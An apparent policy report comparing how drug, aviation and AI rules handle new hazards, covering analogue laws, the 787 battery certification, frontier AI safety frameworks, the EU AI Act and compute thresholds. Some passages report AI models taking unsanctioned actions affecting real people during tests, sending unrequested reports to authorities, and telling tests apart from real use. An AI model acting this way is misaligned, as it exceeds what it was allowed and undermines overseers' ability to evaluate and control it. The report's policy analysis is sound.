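Lawmakers could presume, as the CPSC does, that a developer knows what a reasonable review of its logs would have revealed. They would then have to decide how thorough that review must be. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million for closer examination, but found no further cases as serious as the four. A duty to report every unexpected action could produce far more reports than a state office could read, so a broader definition would still need a threshold of severity or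 potential harm.

The White House has taken the broadest approach so far. On 9 October its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that companies must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) published the full statement, which called the process "not optional". The disclosure requirement would cover the Philadelphia tip and the 20 visa applications that another Anthropic test had sent to the State Department, one of them in May. But the statement did not define an incident or set out any consequences for a company that failed to report one.

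## How can the law cover a new drug or aircraft feature before a rule names it?

Reporting duties help mostly after a product is on sale. Drug and aviation regulators try to act sooner, because chemists and aircraft designers regularly create drugs and features that existing rules don't describe. Drug laws increasingly ban whole groups of substances in advance, defined by their chemical structure or effect. Aviation regulators write a new rule for an unusual feature before they certify the aircraft.

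### Named drugs and families of drugs

Drug law began with hazard lists. The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules, and Britain's Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 sorts them into classes A, B and C. A chemist who slightly alters a listed molecule may produce an unlisted drug with much the same effect.

Temporary listing shortens the delay in adding a new drug to the list. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can add a drug with 30 days' notice to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. The listing lasts two years, and the DEA can extend it by a year. Britain's temporary orders last 12 months while official advisers gather evidence, according to the Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018). They ban unauthorised import, production and supply, but not possession.

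Someone still has to identify each drug before officials can list it. Governments therefore also use class definitions, which describe a core molecule and the changes a chemist might make to it. Britain used them to ban three generations of synthetic cannabinoids, drugs that imitate cannabis, in 2009, 2013 and December 2016. Each definition covered variants that nobody had yet made, but makers kept finding molecules outside it. The 2016 definition also covered many research compounds with no recreational use, and ministers narrowed it in 2019.

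### The American ban on close copies

Congress went further with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986, usually called the Analogue Act. Courts generally treat a substance meant for human consumption as a Schedule I drug, the most restricted kind, if it meets two tests:

1. its chemical structure is substantially similar to that of a drug in Schedule I or II;
2. its stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect is substantially similar to such a drug's or greater, or the seller claims or intends that it is.

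The Federal Analogue Act can cover a new drug that is "substantially similar" to a listed one from the day a chemist first makes it, but the Act does not define that phrase. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal judge in Colorado found the Act too vague to apply to a drug called AET, because chemists disagreed about whether its structure was close enough to those of listed drugs. The DEA listed AET the following year. Most other courts have upheld the Act.

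In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove the defendant either knew the substance was controlled, even without knowing what it was, or knew the features that made it an analogue. Stephen McFadden had supplied "bath salts", powders with effects like those of cocaine, to a video shop in Virginia for $15 a gram. He often labelled them "not for human consumption", wording borrowed from the Act. The Court sent the case back because the jury instructions had not fully explained what prosecutors had to prove about his knowledge.

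McFadden also argued that the Act would be unconstitutionally vague without a stricter test of knowledge. The Court replied that the statute was unambiguous and that a knowledge requirement reduces concerns about vagueness. Chief Justice John Roberts was less sure that knowing a drug's identity should be enough. He gave the example of two cough suppressants, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone. Only hydrocodone is a controlled substance, but many people who could name both drugs would not know that.

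A conviction under the Analogue Act does not put the drug on any list, so prosecutors may have to prove similarity again at the next trial.

### Opioids with a different structure

A test based on chemical structure can miss a drug that has the same effect but a different structure. In February 2018 the DEA temporarily banned fentanyl-related substances as a class, and China, where many of them came from, imposed a similar control in May 2019. New fentanyl variants became much less common, so the class ban probably deterred some copying. But suppliers also turned to nitazenes, a family of opioids that a Swiss company had developed in the 1950s and never sold as medicines. Nitazenes can be as strong as fentanyl or stronger, but the fentanyl definition doesn't cover them because their structure is different.

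Isotonitazene, one of the synthetic opioids called nitazenes, appeared on the American market in 2019, and the DEA listed it temporarily in August 2020. Britain named 14 nitazenes in March 2024 and adopted a class definition in January 2025. Officials in England and Wales registered 52 deaths involving nitazenes in 2023 and 195 in 2024. Better testing may explain part of the rise, and Afghanistan's ban on growing opium may have encouraged dealers to seek heroin substitutes.

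Congress made the American fentanyl class permanent in July 2025. Some scientists had objected that the class could include harmless compounds and even possible overdose antidotes, and that including them would make them harder to study.

### Britain's ban by effect

Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act covers new drugs by their effects, without comparing them with listed ones. Since 26 May 2016 it has been illegal to produce, supply, import or export, for human consumption, any substance that can affect someone's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. The maximum sentence is seven years. Possession for personal use is an offence only in prisons and other places of custody.

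That definition would cover beer and coffee, so the law needs a list of exceptions. The exemptions in the schedule to the *Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* include medicines, alcohol, nicotine, caffeine and drugs that the 1971 Act already controls. An omission from this list restricts a lawful seller rather than leaving a danger uncontrolled, as an omission from a hazard list would. The UK Police Law Blog notes that foods with a natural psychoactive effect, such as nutmeg, are exempt but many herbal remedies are not. The Home Office found no evidence that the Act had harmed trade in exempt substances, but that is little guide to its effect on sellers of products that are not exempt.

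Prosecutors still need a laboratory to match the suspect substance to a reference sample, and for a new compound the police must commission tests of its effect. In 2017 and 2018, the Court of Appeal rejected defendants' arguments that nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, was an exempt medicine or was not psychoactive. Scottish prosecutions did not begin until May 2017 because officials first had to prepare the corroborated evidence that Scottish law requires.

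### What happened after the ban

Six months after the Act took effect, police forces reported that 332 retailers had stopped selling the drugs and that 31 "head shops", which specialised in drug products, had closed. Many shops had stopped earlier, partly under pressure from police and trading standards officers. By the time of the 2018 review, there had been 272 prosecutions in England, Wales and Scotland, leading to 183 convictions. There were 215 prosecutions under the Act in England and Wales in 2017, compared with about 42,000 under the 1971 Act.

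| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Use in the past year, ages 16 to 59, England and Wales | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Use in the past year, ages 16 to 24, England and Wales | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Deaths in a year, England and Wales | 42 | 30 |
| Deaths in a year, Scotland | 125 | 304 |
| Adults in treatment in prisons and other secure settings, England | 3,609 | 4,816 |
| Newly identified substances in a year, UK | 8 | 8 |

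The Home Office thought the Act had probably caused the fall in adult use, since overall drug use had not fallen and people did not seem to be hiding their use from the survey. But the ban applied to the whole country, so there was no comparison group, and a household survey misses people who are homeless or in prison. Ministers also moved the third generation of synthetic cannabinoids to the 1971 Act after seven months, which makes it harder to tell what caused later changes. The Home Office could not measure how many users had switched to other drugs, so it could not determine whether drug use or harm had fallen overall.

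England and Wales had too few deaths to show a trend. In Scotland, most of the increase involved etizolam, a sedative related to Valium, usually taken with other drugs such as heroin or methadone. Deaths involving etizolam rose from 100 to 259, although selling it for people to take was illegal for almost all of the second year.

In December 2016, government advisers recommended temporary orders for etizolam and the synthetic opioid U-47,700. The minister refused because a temporary order would have removed the offence of possessing the drugs in prison. Both drugs went on the permanent list in June 2017. Until then, the general ban covered them, but with lighter penalties and no offence of possession outside custody.

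The Home Office concluded that the Act had achieved most of its main aims. Transform, which campaigns for the legal regulation of drugs, called the results an extensive failure in *Psychoactive substances act* (2018) because street dealers had taken over the trade. They disagreed largely about how much ending open sales matters if dealers replace the shops. They agreed that the Act had not ended the "cat and mouse" game between chemists and lawmakers over new drugs, as it was supposed to do. The Home Office suggested that chemists might still be designing drugs to avoid the laws of other countries or the heavier penalties of the 1971 Act.

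### Special conditions for new aircraft

An airliner design needs a type certificate, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants in the United States after checking the design against its regulations. Under section 21.16 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), if a "novel or unusual design feature" makes existing standards inadequate, the FAA writes special conditions to provide an equivalent level of safety. The applicant must show that the design meets these conditions.

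The FAA usually proposes conditions and takes comments first, but it can move faster. Its conditions for lithium-ion batteries on the Boeing 777-300ER took effect on 1 June 2007, about two months before comments closed (FAA, 2007). Each set applies to a particular design. Judging by their serial numbers, the FAA issued roughly 530 sets for large aircraft between September 2007 and April 2026, or nearly 30 a year.

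One of the FAA's latest sets of special conditions covers non-rechargeable lithium batteries on Boeing 757s that Honeywell modifies. The general rules have therefore lagged behind battery technology for almost two decades, but the FAA can fill the gap by issuing special conditions each time an applicant proposes such a battery.

### How the 787's batteries passed

In March 2003, Boeing applied to certify the 787, which would use large lithium-ion batteries. The general rules on aircraft batteries dated from 1965, and the FAA had added requirements for nickel-cadmium batteries in 1977 and 1978 after a rise in fires and failures. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007) noted that phone makers and the electric vehicle industry had already had safety problems with lithium-ion batteries. The batteries' flammable liquid could feed a fire, and their cells were prone to *thermal runaway*, in which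 heat and pressure keep building by themselves.

The FAA set nine conditions, covering charging, toxic gases, crew warnings, maintenance and other matters. The second required the design to prevent "self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure". The pilots' union asked for a way to put out a battery fire in flight. The FAA replied that its requirements were intended to prevent such fires, and made no change.

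The second condition was a goal-based rule, so Boeing had to show how the battery would meet it. The NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the American accident investigators' report, describes the main steps:

1. Boeing concluded that only overcharging could make a battery catch fire, and added protection against it.
2. The battery maker, GS Yuasa, tested the effect of a short circuit by driving a nail through one cell. The cell released smoke, but its neighbours did not fail.
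3. GS Yuasa looked at about 14,000 similar cells in industrial use and found no failures. From this, Boeing estimated that a 787 battery cell would vent, or release gas or liquid, about once in 10 million flight hours.

On 7 January 2013, cleaners found smoke in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston. One cell in a battery had short-circuited, and thermal runaway had spread to the other seven. Nine days later another 787 made an emergency landing in Japan after a battery failed in flight. The whole fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours:

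52,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.0052 expected failures

If Boeing's estimate had been right, the chance of two or more failures by then would have been about 1 in 74,000.

### What went wrong with the estimate

The main problem may have been how the industrial cells were used, rather than how many there were. If all 14,000 had run for a year without a failure, statisticians could be 95% confident that an eight-cell battery in the same use would fail less than about once in 5 million hours, which is fairly close to Boeing's figure. But the investigators found no documented analysis of whether the 787's batteries would face similar conditions. An aircraft battery, for example, goes through changes in altitude that an industrial one does not.

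GS Yuasa's nail test was also a poor guide because it used an early version of the battery, below the maximum operating temperature and without the electrical grounding it would have on the aircraft. Japan's transport safety board later produced thermal runaway in tests with the ground wire connected but not without it (JTSB 2014). American investigators found that, at the maximum temperature, runaway spread through the whole battery even without grounding.

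Boeing's safety assessment did not state its assumption that thermal runaway in one cell would not spread to the others. The Boeing staff who carried out checks on the FAA's behalf and the FAA's own engineers all missed the problem. The FAA approved the test plan without requiring a thermal runaway test of the final battery. It had identified the new technology and the specific danger more than five years before the Boston fire, but it accepted weak evidence about how likely and how severe a failure would be.

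The FAA grounded American 787s on 16 January, and other countries did the same. Boeing added insulation between the cells, changed the charging system and put each battery in a steel enclosure with a duct to the outside. The directive that let the aircraft return to service took effect on 26 April. The enclosure gives some protection whatever starts the fire, as a smoke-tight refuge does on an oil platform. In January 2014 a cell vented in a parked 787 in Japan, but the failure did not spread through the battery.

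Regulators can also fail to notice that a feature is new. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. An international panel of regulators concluded that the FAA would probably have examined the software more closely if the agency's technical staff had fully understood how it worked.

### Banning an effect or reviewing what is new

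| Method | What brings something new under control | Who has to prove what | Main cost to lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug class definition | A structure that fits the description | Prosecutors prove that the molecule fits | Researchers face controls on harmless compounds |
| Analogue Act | Similar structure and effect | Prosecutors prove similarity and knowledge | Sellers may not know a drug's status until a trial |
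| Psychoactive Substances Act | An effect on the mind | Prosecutors prove the effect and the offence | Sellers lose harmless products that are not exempt |
| Special conditions | A novel or unusual feature | The maker shows that the design meets the conditions | Makers pay for tests and may wait, even if the design is safe |

A ban that defines drugs by their effect covers a new substance before anyone has noticed it, and it doesn't need the seller's cooperation. However, it treats a mild relaxant much like a dangerous sedative until someone changes the exemptions. A review can distinguish between them and approve the safe one, but it can take years. Four and a half years passed between Boeing's application and the final battery conditions, although design work continued during that time.

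A review also depends on people asking for permission. Boeing had to apply for certification because airlines can't legally carry passengers in an uncertified airliner, but a street dealer has no reason to seek approval for a new drug. Catch-all export controls fall between these two cases, since they require a licence for unlisted goods only if the use or user is suspect.

In 2013, New Zealand introduced a review for recreational drugs, banning new psychoactive products unless the maker could show that they posed no more than a low risk. Some products stayed on sale under interim approvals until Parliament cancelled these in May 2014, after public complaints about harm. Parliament also barred makers from using animal tests to support an application, which made low risk very hard to prove. No product won full approval in the first ten years, so the review amounted to a ban for sellers.

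## Do AI laws and company safety frameworks use lists or duties?

Most AI companies and American states have started with lists, as drug law did. They name specific dangers, and a model that poses other dangers triggers few duties. The European Union is the main exception, because it also requires developers to look for unlisted risks.

The table sorts four current rules by the two questions from the opening section: which hazards the rule covers, and what the duty holder must do about them.

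| | The rule prescribes the steps | The rule sets a goal and leaves the means open |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed set of hazards** | California's SB 53: publish a safety framework and report certain incidents | Google's framework: bring the risk from listed capabilities down to an acceptable level |
| **Open set of hazards** | EU Code of Practice: follow a set process to identify systemic risks, and report the results | Article 55 of the EU AI Act: assess and mitigate systemic risks |

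These placements are approximate. SB 53, for example, specifies the topics a framework must cover but lets each company choose its own thresholds and safeguards.

### How Google's levels work

Version 3.1 of Google's framework, published in April 2026, covers four domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and machine learning research combined with misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Rijo counted five critical capability levels across these domains and two of a new, lower kind. The framework uses three kinds of marker:

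- A *critical capability level* is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along a path Google has foreseen.
- An *alert threshold* is slightly lower. It warns that a model may reach the critical level before the next scheduled assessment.
- A *tracked capability level*, new in version 3.1, marks the point at which a model could cause "significant but not severe" harm.

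If tests show that a model has passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, Google works out how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response. If the model reaches that level, Google must write a safety case before general release. It also recommends stronger security for the model's weights, which may include background checks on staff and a round-the-clock search for intruders.

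These are mostly goals, and Google keeps a lot of discretion over how to meet them. It can accept weaker security if other companies don't protect similar models any better. It can also conclude that a release adds little risk because a rival's equally capable model is already available with few safeguards.

A model reaches one tracked level, for stealth and situational awareness, when Google "cannot rule out" that the model could significantly undermine human control. Missing evidence therefore counts against the model, whereas under OSHA's general duty clause it counts against the regulator. But *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis from the research centre GovAI, called the definition vague and found it unclear which tests would show whether a model has reached the level. It also noted that Google does not explain how "significant" harm from CBRN weapons differs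 in practice from "severe" harm.

Google judges its own results. A model reaches one of the research levels if its use has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration, although models were automating some parts of the research. Outsiders would find this conclusion hard to check because much of the evidence is inside the company.

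Google uses its internal risk lists, its own experts and outside research to find new domains. The framework sets no particular test for this search and no deadline except that Google must review the whole document at least once a year.

### What gets a danger onto the list

OpenAI has published criteria for admitting a danger to its list. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a "tracked category" must meet all five:

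1. *Plausible*: someone can describe how a frontier model would lead to severe harm.
2. *Measurable*: tests can show how close a model is to that ability.
3. *Severe*: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. *Net new*: nobody could do the same thing at that scale or cost with older tools.
5. *Instantaneous or irremediable*: the harm is felt at once, or nobody could feasibly put it right.

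The criteria keep the list short and testable, but the first two almost guarantee that it will omit unforeseen hazards, because nobody can describe how an unimagined harm would happen or build a test for it. OpenAI puts some dangers that fall short of the criteria into "research categories", which it studies without applying the same safeguards. These included a model's ability to copy itself and its ability to hide what it can do. In the first version of the framework, in December 2023, OpenAI also promised to keep searching for "unknown unknowns".

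Anthropic has changed its list more than once. Its September 2023 policy described the risks broadly, as catastrophic misuse and models that could survive and replicate on their own. The October 2024 version set thresholds for CBRN weapons and AI research, and listed cyberattacks only as something to investigate. In 2026 the company began publishing risk reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes the August report as divided by type of risk and then by threat model. Outsiders review parts of these reports, but METR observed in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the section relied substantially on non-public evidence.

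| Company | First list | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Google | May 2024: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, machine learning research | February 2025: autonomy dropped, biosecurity widened to CBRN, deceptive alignment added. September 2025: harmful manipulation added. April 2026: misalignment merged with machine learning research |
| OpenAI | December 2023: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion, model autonomy | April 2025: persuasion dropped, nuclear and radiological risks moved to research, autonomy replaced by AI self-improvement |
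| Anthropic | September 2023: catastrophic misuse, autonomous replication | October 2024: CBRN weapons and AI research. 2026: chemical and biological weapons, automated research, sabotage by misaligned models |

*Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, lists Google's original domains. Version 2.0 added deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims from its developers.

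All three companies revised their lists within about 17 months of first publishing them, so their lists are easier to change than the select agent list. They are also easier to shorten, because companies don't have to publish a proposal or take comments first, whereas HHS did both before it dropped five agents. California's SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the change.

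### Harmful manipulation on and off the lists

The companies' treatment of persuasion shows how differently they can judge the same danger.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI lists persuasion as one of four tracked categories |
| April 2025 | OpenAI drops it |
| July 2025 | The EU Code of Practice names harmful manipulation as one of four specified risks |
| September 2025 | Google adds a critical level for it; a week later California enacts SB 53 without it |
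| October 2026 | Google reports an assessment of Gemini 4 Argon against its level |

OpenAI said it would handle persuasion outside the framework, through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Persuasion probably fits the fifth criterion poorly, because propaganda usually works slowly and people can answer it.

Google took a similar view of the facts but still listed the danger. Its level covers a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, where severe harm could reasonably result. Google recommends only moderate security, citing the slower pace of the harm and society's ability to defend itself. AiNews' *DeepMind expands Frontier Safety Framework with new AI risk domains* called the new level the most significant change in version 3.0, though Google still labels it exploratory.

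Google listed manipulation about 21 months after OpenAI first did. The EU Code may have prompted the addition, since Google had signed it that summer, but Google DeepMind had also published research on persuasive AI in 2024. The companies knew about the hazard but disagreed about whether it was severe and sudden enough to list, and a faster revision process would not have settled the disagreement.

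### How well do companies look for unknown risks?

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, assessed twelve of these frameworks in December 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored each against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They supported each of the 780 scores with a quotation from the framework and their reasons.

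Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Dimension | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
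| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. These criteria concern open-ended red teaming, in which testers probe a model without deciding beforehand what to look for. The frameworks tended to focus on predefined categories, such as CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, and to lack a defined process for detecting other threats. Every company also scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate.

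These scores measure only written commitments, and a company may run open-ended tests that it hasn't committed to. The study also didn't assess the quality of the commitments it found. Scoring required judgement, and one co-author, Siméon Campos, had helped design the benchmark the study used. But the near-zero scores are hard to attribute to harsh marking, because the researchers quoted what each framework contained and others can check it.

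The scores predate Google's version 3.1 and Anthropic's risk reports. Google's new edition describes in more detail how the company identifies risks, which might earn it a few more points, but the company brings in outside experts only "as needed", according to the GovAI analysis. The tests have also become less dependable. Bengio and colleagues found that models more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected even if it is on the list.

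### Europe's duty to look for other risks

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, is the closest thing in AI law to a general duty. It requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test those models, and to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at European level. Developers must also protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

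The Act defines systemic risk by its effects, so a harm can qualify without appearing on a list of hazards. The definition covers significant harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread widely and that comes from the abilities of the most capable models. But it includes only "actual or reasonably foreseeable" negative effects, a limit similar to the one British courts have read into the 1974 Act. A developer could argue that an unprecedented harm was not foreseeable.

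The Code of Practice of July 2025 explains how to comply. A company that signs it takes these steps:

1. *Treat four risks as systemic in every case.* They are CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
2. *Look for others.* The company compiles a list of further risks that the model could pose, using what it knows about the model, similar models and past incidents, and decides which are systemic.
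3. *Test the model.* This includes open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, the practice on which most frameworks scored near zero.
4. *Decide whether the risks are acceptable.* The company sets its own criteria and must justify them.
5. *Report.* It sends its framework and a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office.

The Code combines a list with a duty, as export law does. The company has to show that it searched, so officials can object to a poor search before any harm occurs. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code. Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with Article 55.

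The second step, in which companies look for risks beyond the four listed, is the weak point. The listed risks already have years of research and ready-made tests behind them, while a company that finds a fifth gives itself extra work and possibly a reason to delay its product. Chemical companies would have had much the same incentive not to find hazards if their own hazard analyses had decided whether the full rule applied to them.

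### The American states' closed definitions

California's SB 53 depends on its definition of "catastrophic risk". Mass casualties or costly damage alone do not meet it. The harm must also come from a model that does one of these things:

- gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
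- evades the control of its developer or user.

Suppose a model persuaded thousands of people to stop taking a necessary medicine, and hundreds died. That would easily meet the threshold for deaths, but it might not fit any of the three categories. A lawyer could perhaps argue that the model had evaded its developer's control.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, but it does not require them to keep the risk below any particular level. Developers can be fined up to $1 million for breaking their own framework, although Stelling and colleagues found it legally unclear what would count as a violation. A company's own list can therefore become binding, which gives the company a reason to promise less. Anthropic and OpenAI have published separate compliance frameworks for SB 53 and the European rules, while Google appears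 to use one document for everything.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows California's law. The amendments removed a stronger duty from the version the legislature passed in June 2025, which had forbidden large developers to deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

California had come close to enacting a broader duty in 2024. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks of "critical harms". The bill listed mass-casualty weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and serious crimes by poorly supervised models, then added other grave harms of comparable severity. Britain's 1992 definition of a major offshore accident also ended its list with a catch-all. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, SB 1047 would also have put obligations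 on providers of computing power and on auditors.

CSIS also compared the risks these laws and bills name. All the American ones cover CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes committed with minimal human control, and most add loss of control. Only the European rules also cover risks such as large-scale manipulation or violations of rights.

### Proposals in Congress

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would override some state laws and, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, require outside audits. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* describes a federal centre that would license the auditors and write voluntary standards.

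The proposals of late 2026 go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, each of which would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, much as an airliner needs a certificate before it carries passengers. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Of the three bills, this one comes closest to imposing an open-ended duty, because its liability would cover unintended actions that nobody had listed.

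Anthropic made its own proposal in June. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists the four risks the proposal covers: biological weapons, large-scale discovery of software vulnerabilities, loss of control, and AI that automates its own development. Anthropic (2026) expected that the set of risks "may need to be adjusted over time", so this is a closed list with a plan for revising it.

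### A threshold that aged

These American duties apply only to frontier models. California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. CSIS traces this kind of threshold to President Biden's executive order of October 2023. No publicly known model had reached 10²⁶ operations at that time.

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released new data on the company's training runs in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set new performance records. Kaplan attributed this to better algorithms, which get more ability out of each operation.

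Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model that needed 10²⁶ operations in late 2023 would need far fewer three years later:

10²⁶ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴

The model would have the same ability, but it would now be well below the American threshold and below the European threshold of 10²⁵.

Part of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. California's definition counts operations from this later stage. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic's figure does too. A commenter pointed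 out that the statement covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's largest may still be above the threshold.

That possibility matters because some duties attach to the company and others to the model.

| Provision | Effect on a model below 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|
| SB 53: safety report on each new frontier model | Does not apply to this model |
| SB 53: incident reports | Do not apply to incidents involving only this model |
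| SB 53: published framework | Applies if the company is large and has trained another model above the line, but need not cover this one |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Broadly the same as SB 53 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Applies if the model is above 10²⁵, or if the Commission designates it |
| Company frameworks | Depends on the model's abilities, with no fixed compute threshold in Google's case |

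A developer with at least one model above SB 53's training-compute threshold therefore remains covered as a company. A developer that trained only efficient models below the threshold would fall outside the law altogether, however capable those models were. Newsom had raised a similar concern when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He signed SB 53 a year later with the same compute threshold.

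The European threshold is more robust because it is a presumption. A developer above it can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it based on the model's abilities and number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new Act. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definition every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset its threshold from the same date.

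Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending. If efficiency improved threefold a year, lowering the threshold tenfold would offset about two years of those gains. The proposal acknowledges that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense.

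Another possibility is to measure the result of the first training stage directly. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on how well their models predict text. Kaplan replied that a limit on this measure alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, much as chip designers responded to the export thresholds by changing features the rule did not measure. Kaplan would combine tests of the finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI contributes to building its successors. Independent evaluators would have access to the laboratories' internal processes.

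## Which lessons carry over to AI capability thresholds?

Kaplan's proposal would improve the measurements behind a list. Schuett and colleagues would start with a general duty under close supervision and add detailed rules as regulators learn what works.

### Principles first, rules later

Under this plan, lawmakers would require developers to follow a broad principle, such as reducing the risks from their systems to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent evaluators would then watch how companies comply. They would need powers to demand information, might require a safety case before each release, and might base staff permanently in developers' offices. Governments would hire enough experts to judge the companies' arguments themselves. As good practice emerged, regulators would turn it into rules.

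Some requirements, such as what companies must report about their models, could be specific rules from the start. Requirements for labeling AI-generated material could also be fairly specific, because other fields already have suitable standards. Requirements for preventing misuse should stay general while the best techniques keep changing.

American nuclear regulation started with concrete rules and later added broader principles. Schuett and colleagues accept that rules should come first if adequate safety measures already exist, people outside the companies can improve those measures as well as the companies can, and legal certainty is a main aim. They did not think AI met these conditions in 2024.

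### Seven assumptions, two years later

The plan depends on seven assumptions, and the events of 2025 and 2026 support some better than others.

1. *The risks are poorly understood and change quickly.* This still holds. In August 2026 OpenAI admitted that its safety rules were outdated and began rewriting them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).
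2. *Safety practices are immature.* This is mostly true, but one practice may be ready to become a rule. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which the model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did then. It has since changed that practice, and OpenAI and Anthropic have also restricted live internet access after incidents of their own.
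3. *Developers are best placed to improve safety.* They have the models, the money and many of the researchers. But outsiders can find weaknesses that a company missed. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion.
4. *Companies' interests differ from the public's.* OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August, so a company will sometimes accept a cost for safety. It also chose when to stop and when to resume. Schuett and colleagues were unsure which design this assumption favours, because a company might abuse the freedom that principles allow or look for gaps in rules.
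5. *Regulators lack expertise and information.* Britain's institute can now test frontier models itself, but outsiders often still need a company's consent to see inside. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies agreed to take part in a study of the AI agents they use internally.
6. *Regulators can judge a company's safety practices more easily than they can write detailed rules.* There is little direct evidence. METR's reviews suggest that specialists can find flaws in an argument and still be unsure whether its conclusion is right.
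7. *Developers can cope with legal uncertainty.* The largest can. If training a capable model keeps getting cheaper, smaller companies with fewer lawyers may come under the same duty.

The assumption that regulators can judge safety practices probably matters most. If they can't, a broad duty leaves companies to decide for themselves what is safe enough.

### What a named capability makes possible

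A regulator can test for a named capability, have an outside laboratory repeat the test, and tell a company exactly which requirement it broke. A broad duty may not allow any of this where the industry has no accepted practice, as EPA found with reactive chemicals and OSHA found with heat exposure on an Ohio roof. An official who accused an AI developer of doing too little about misalignment would also struggle to say how much would be enough.

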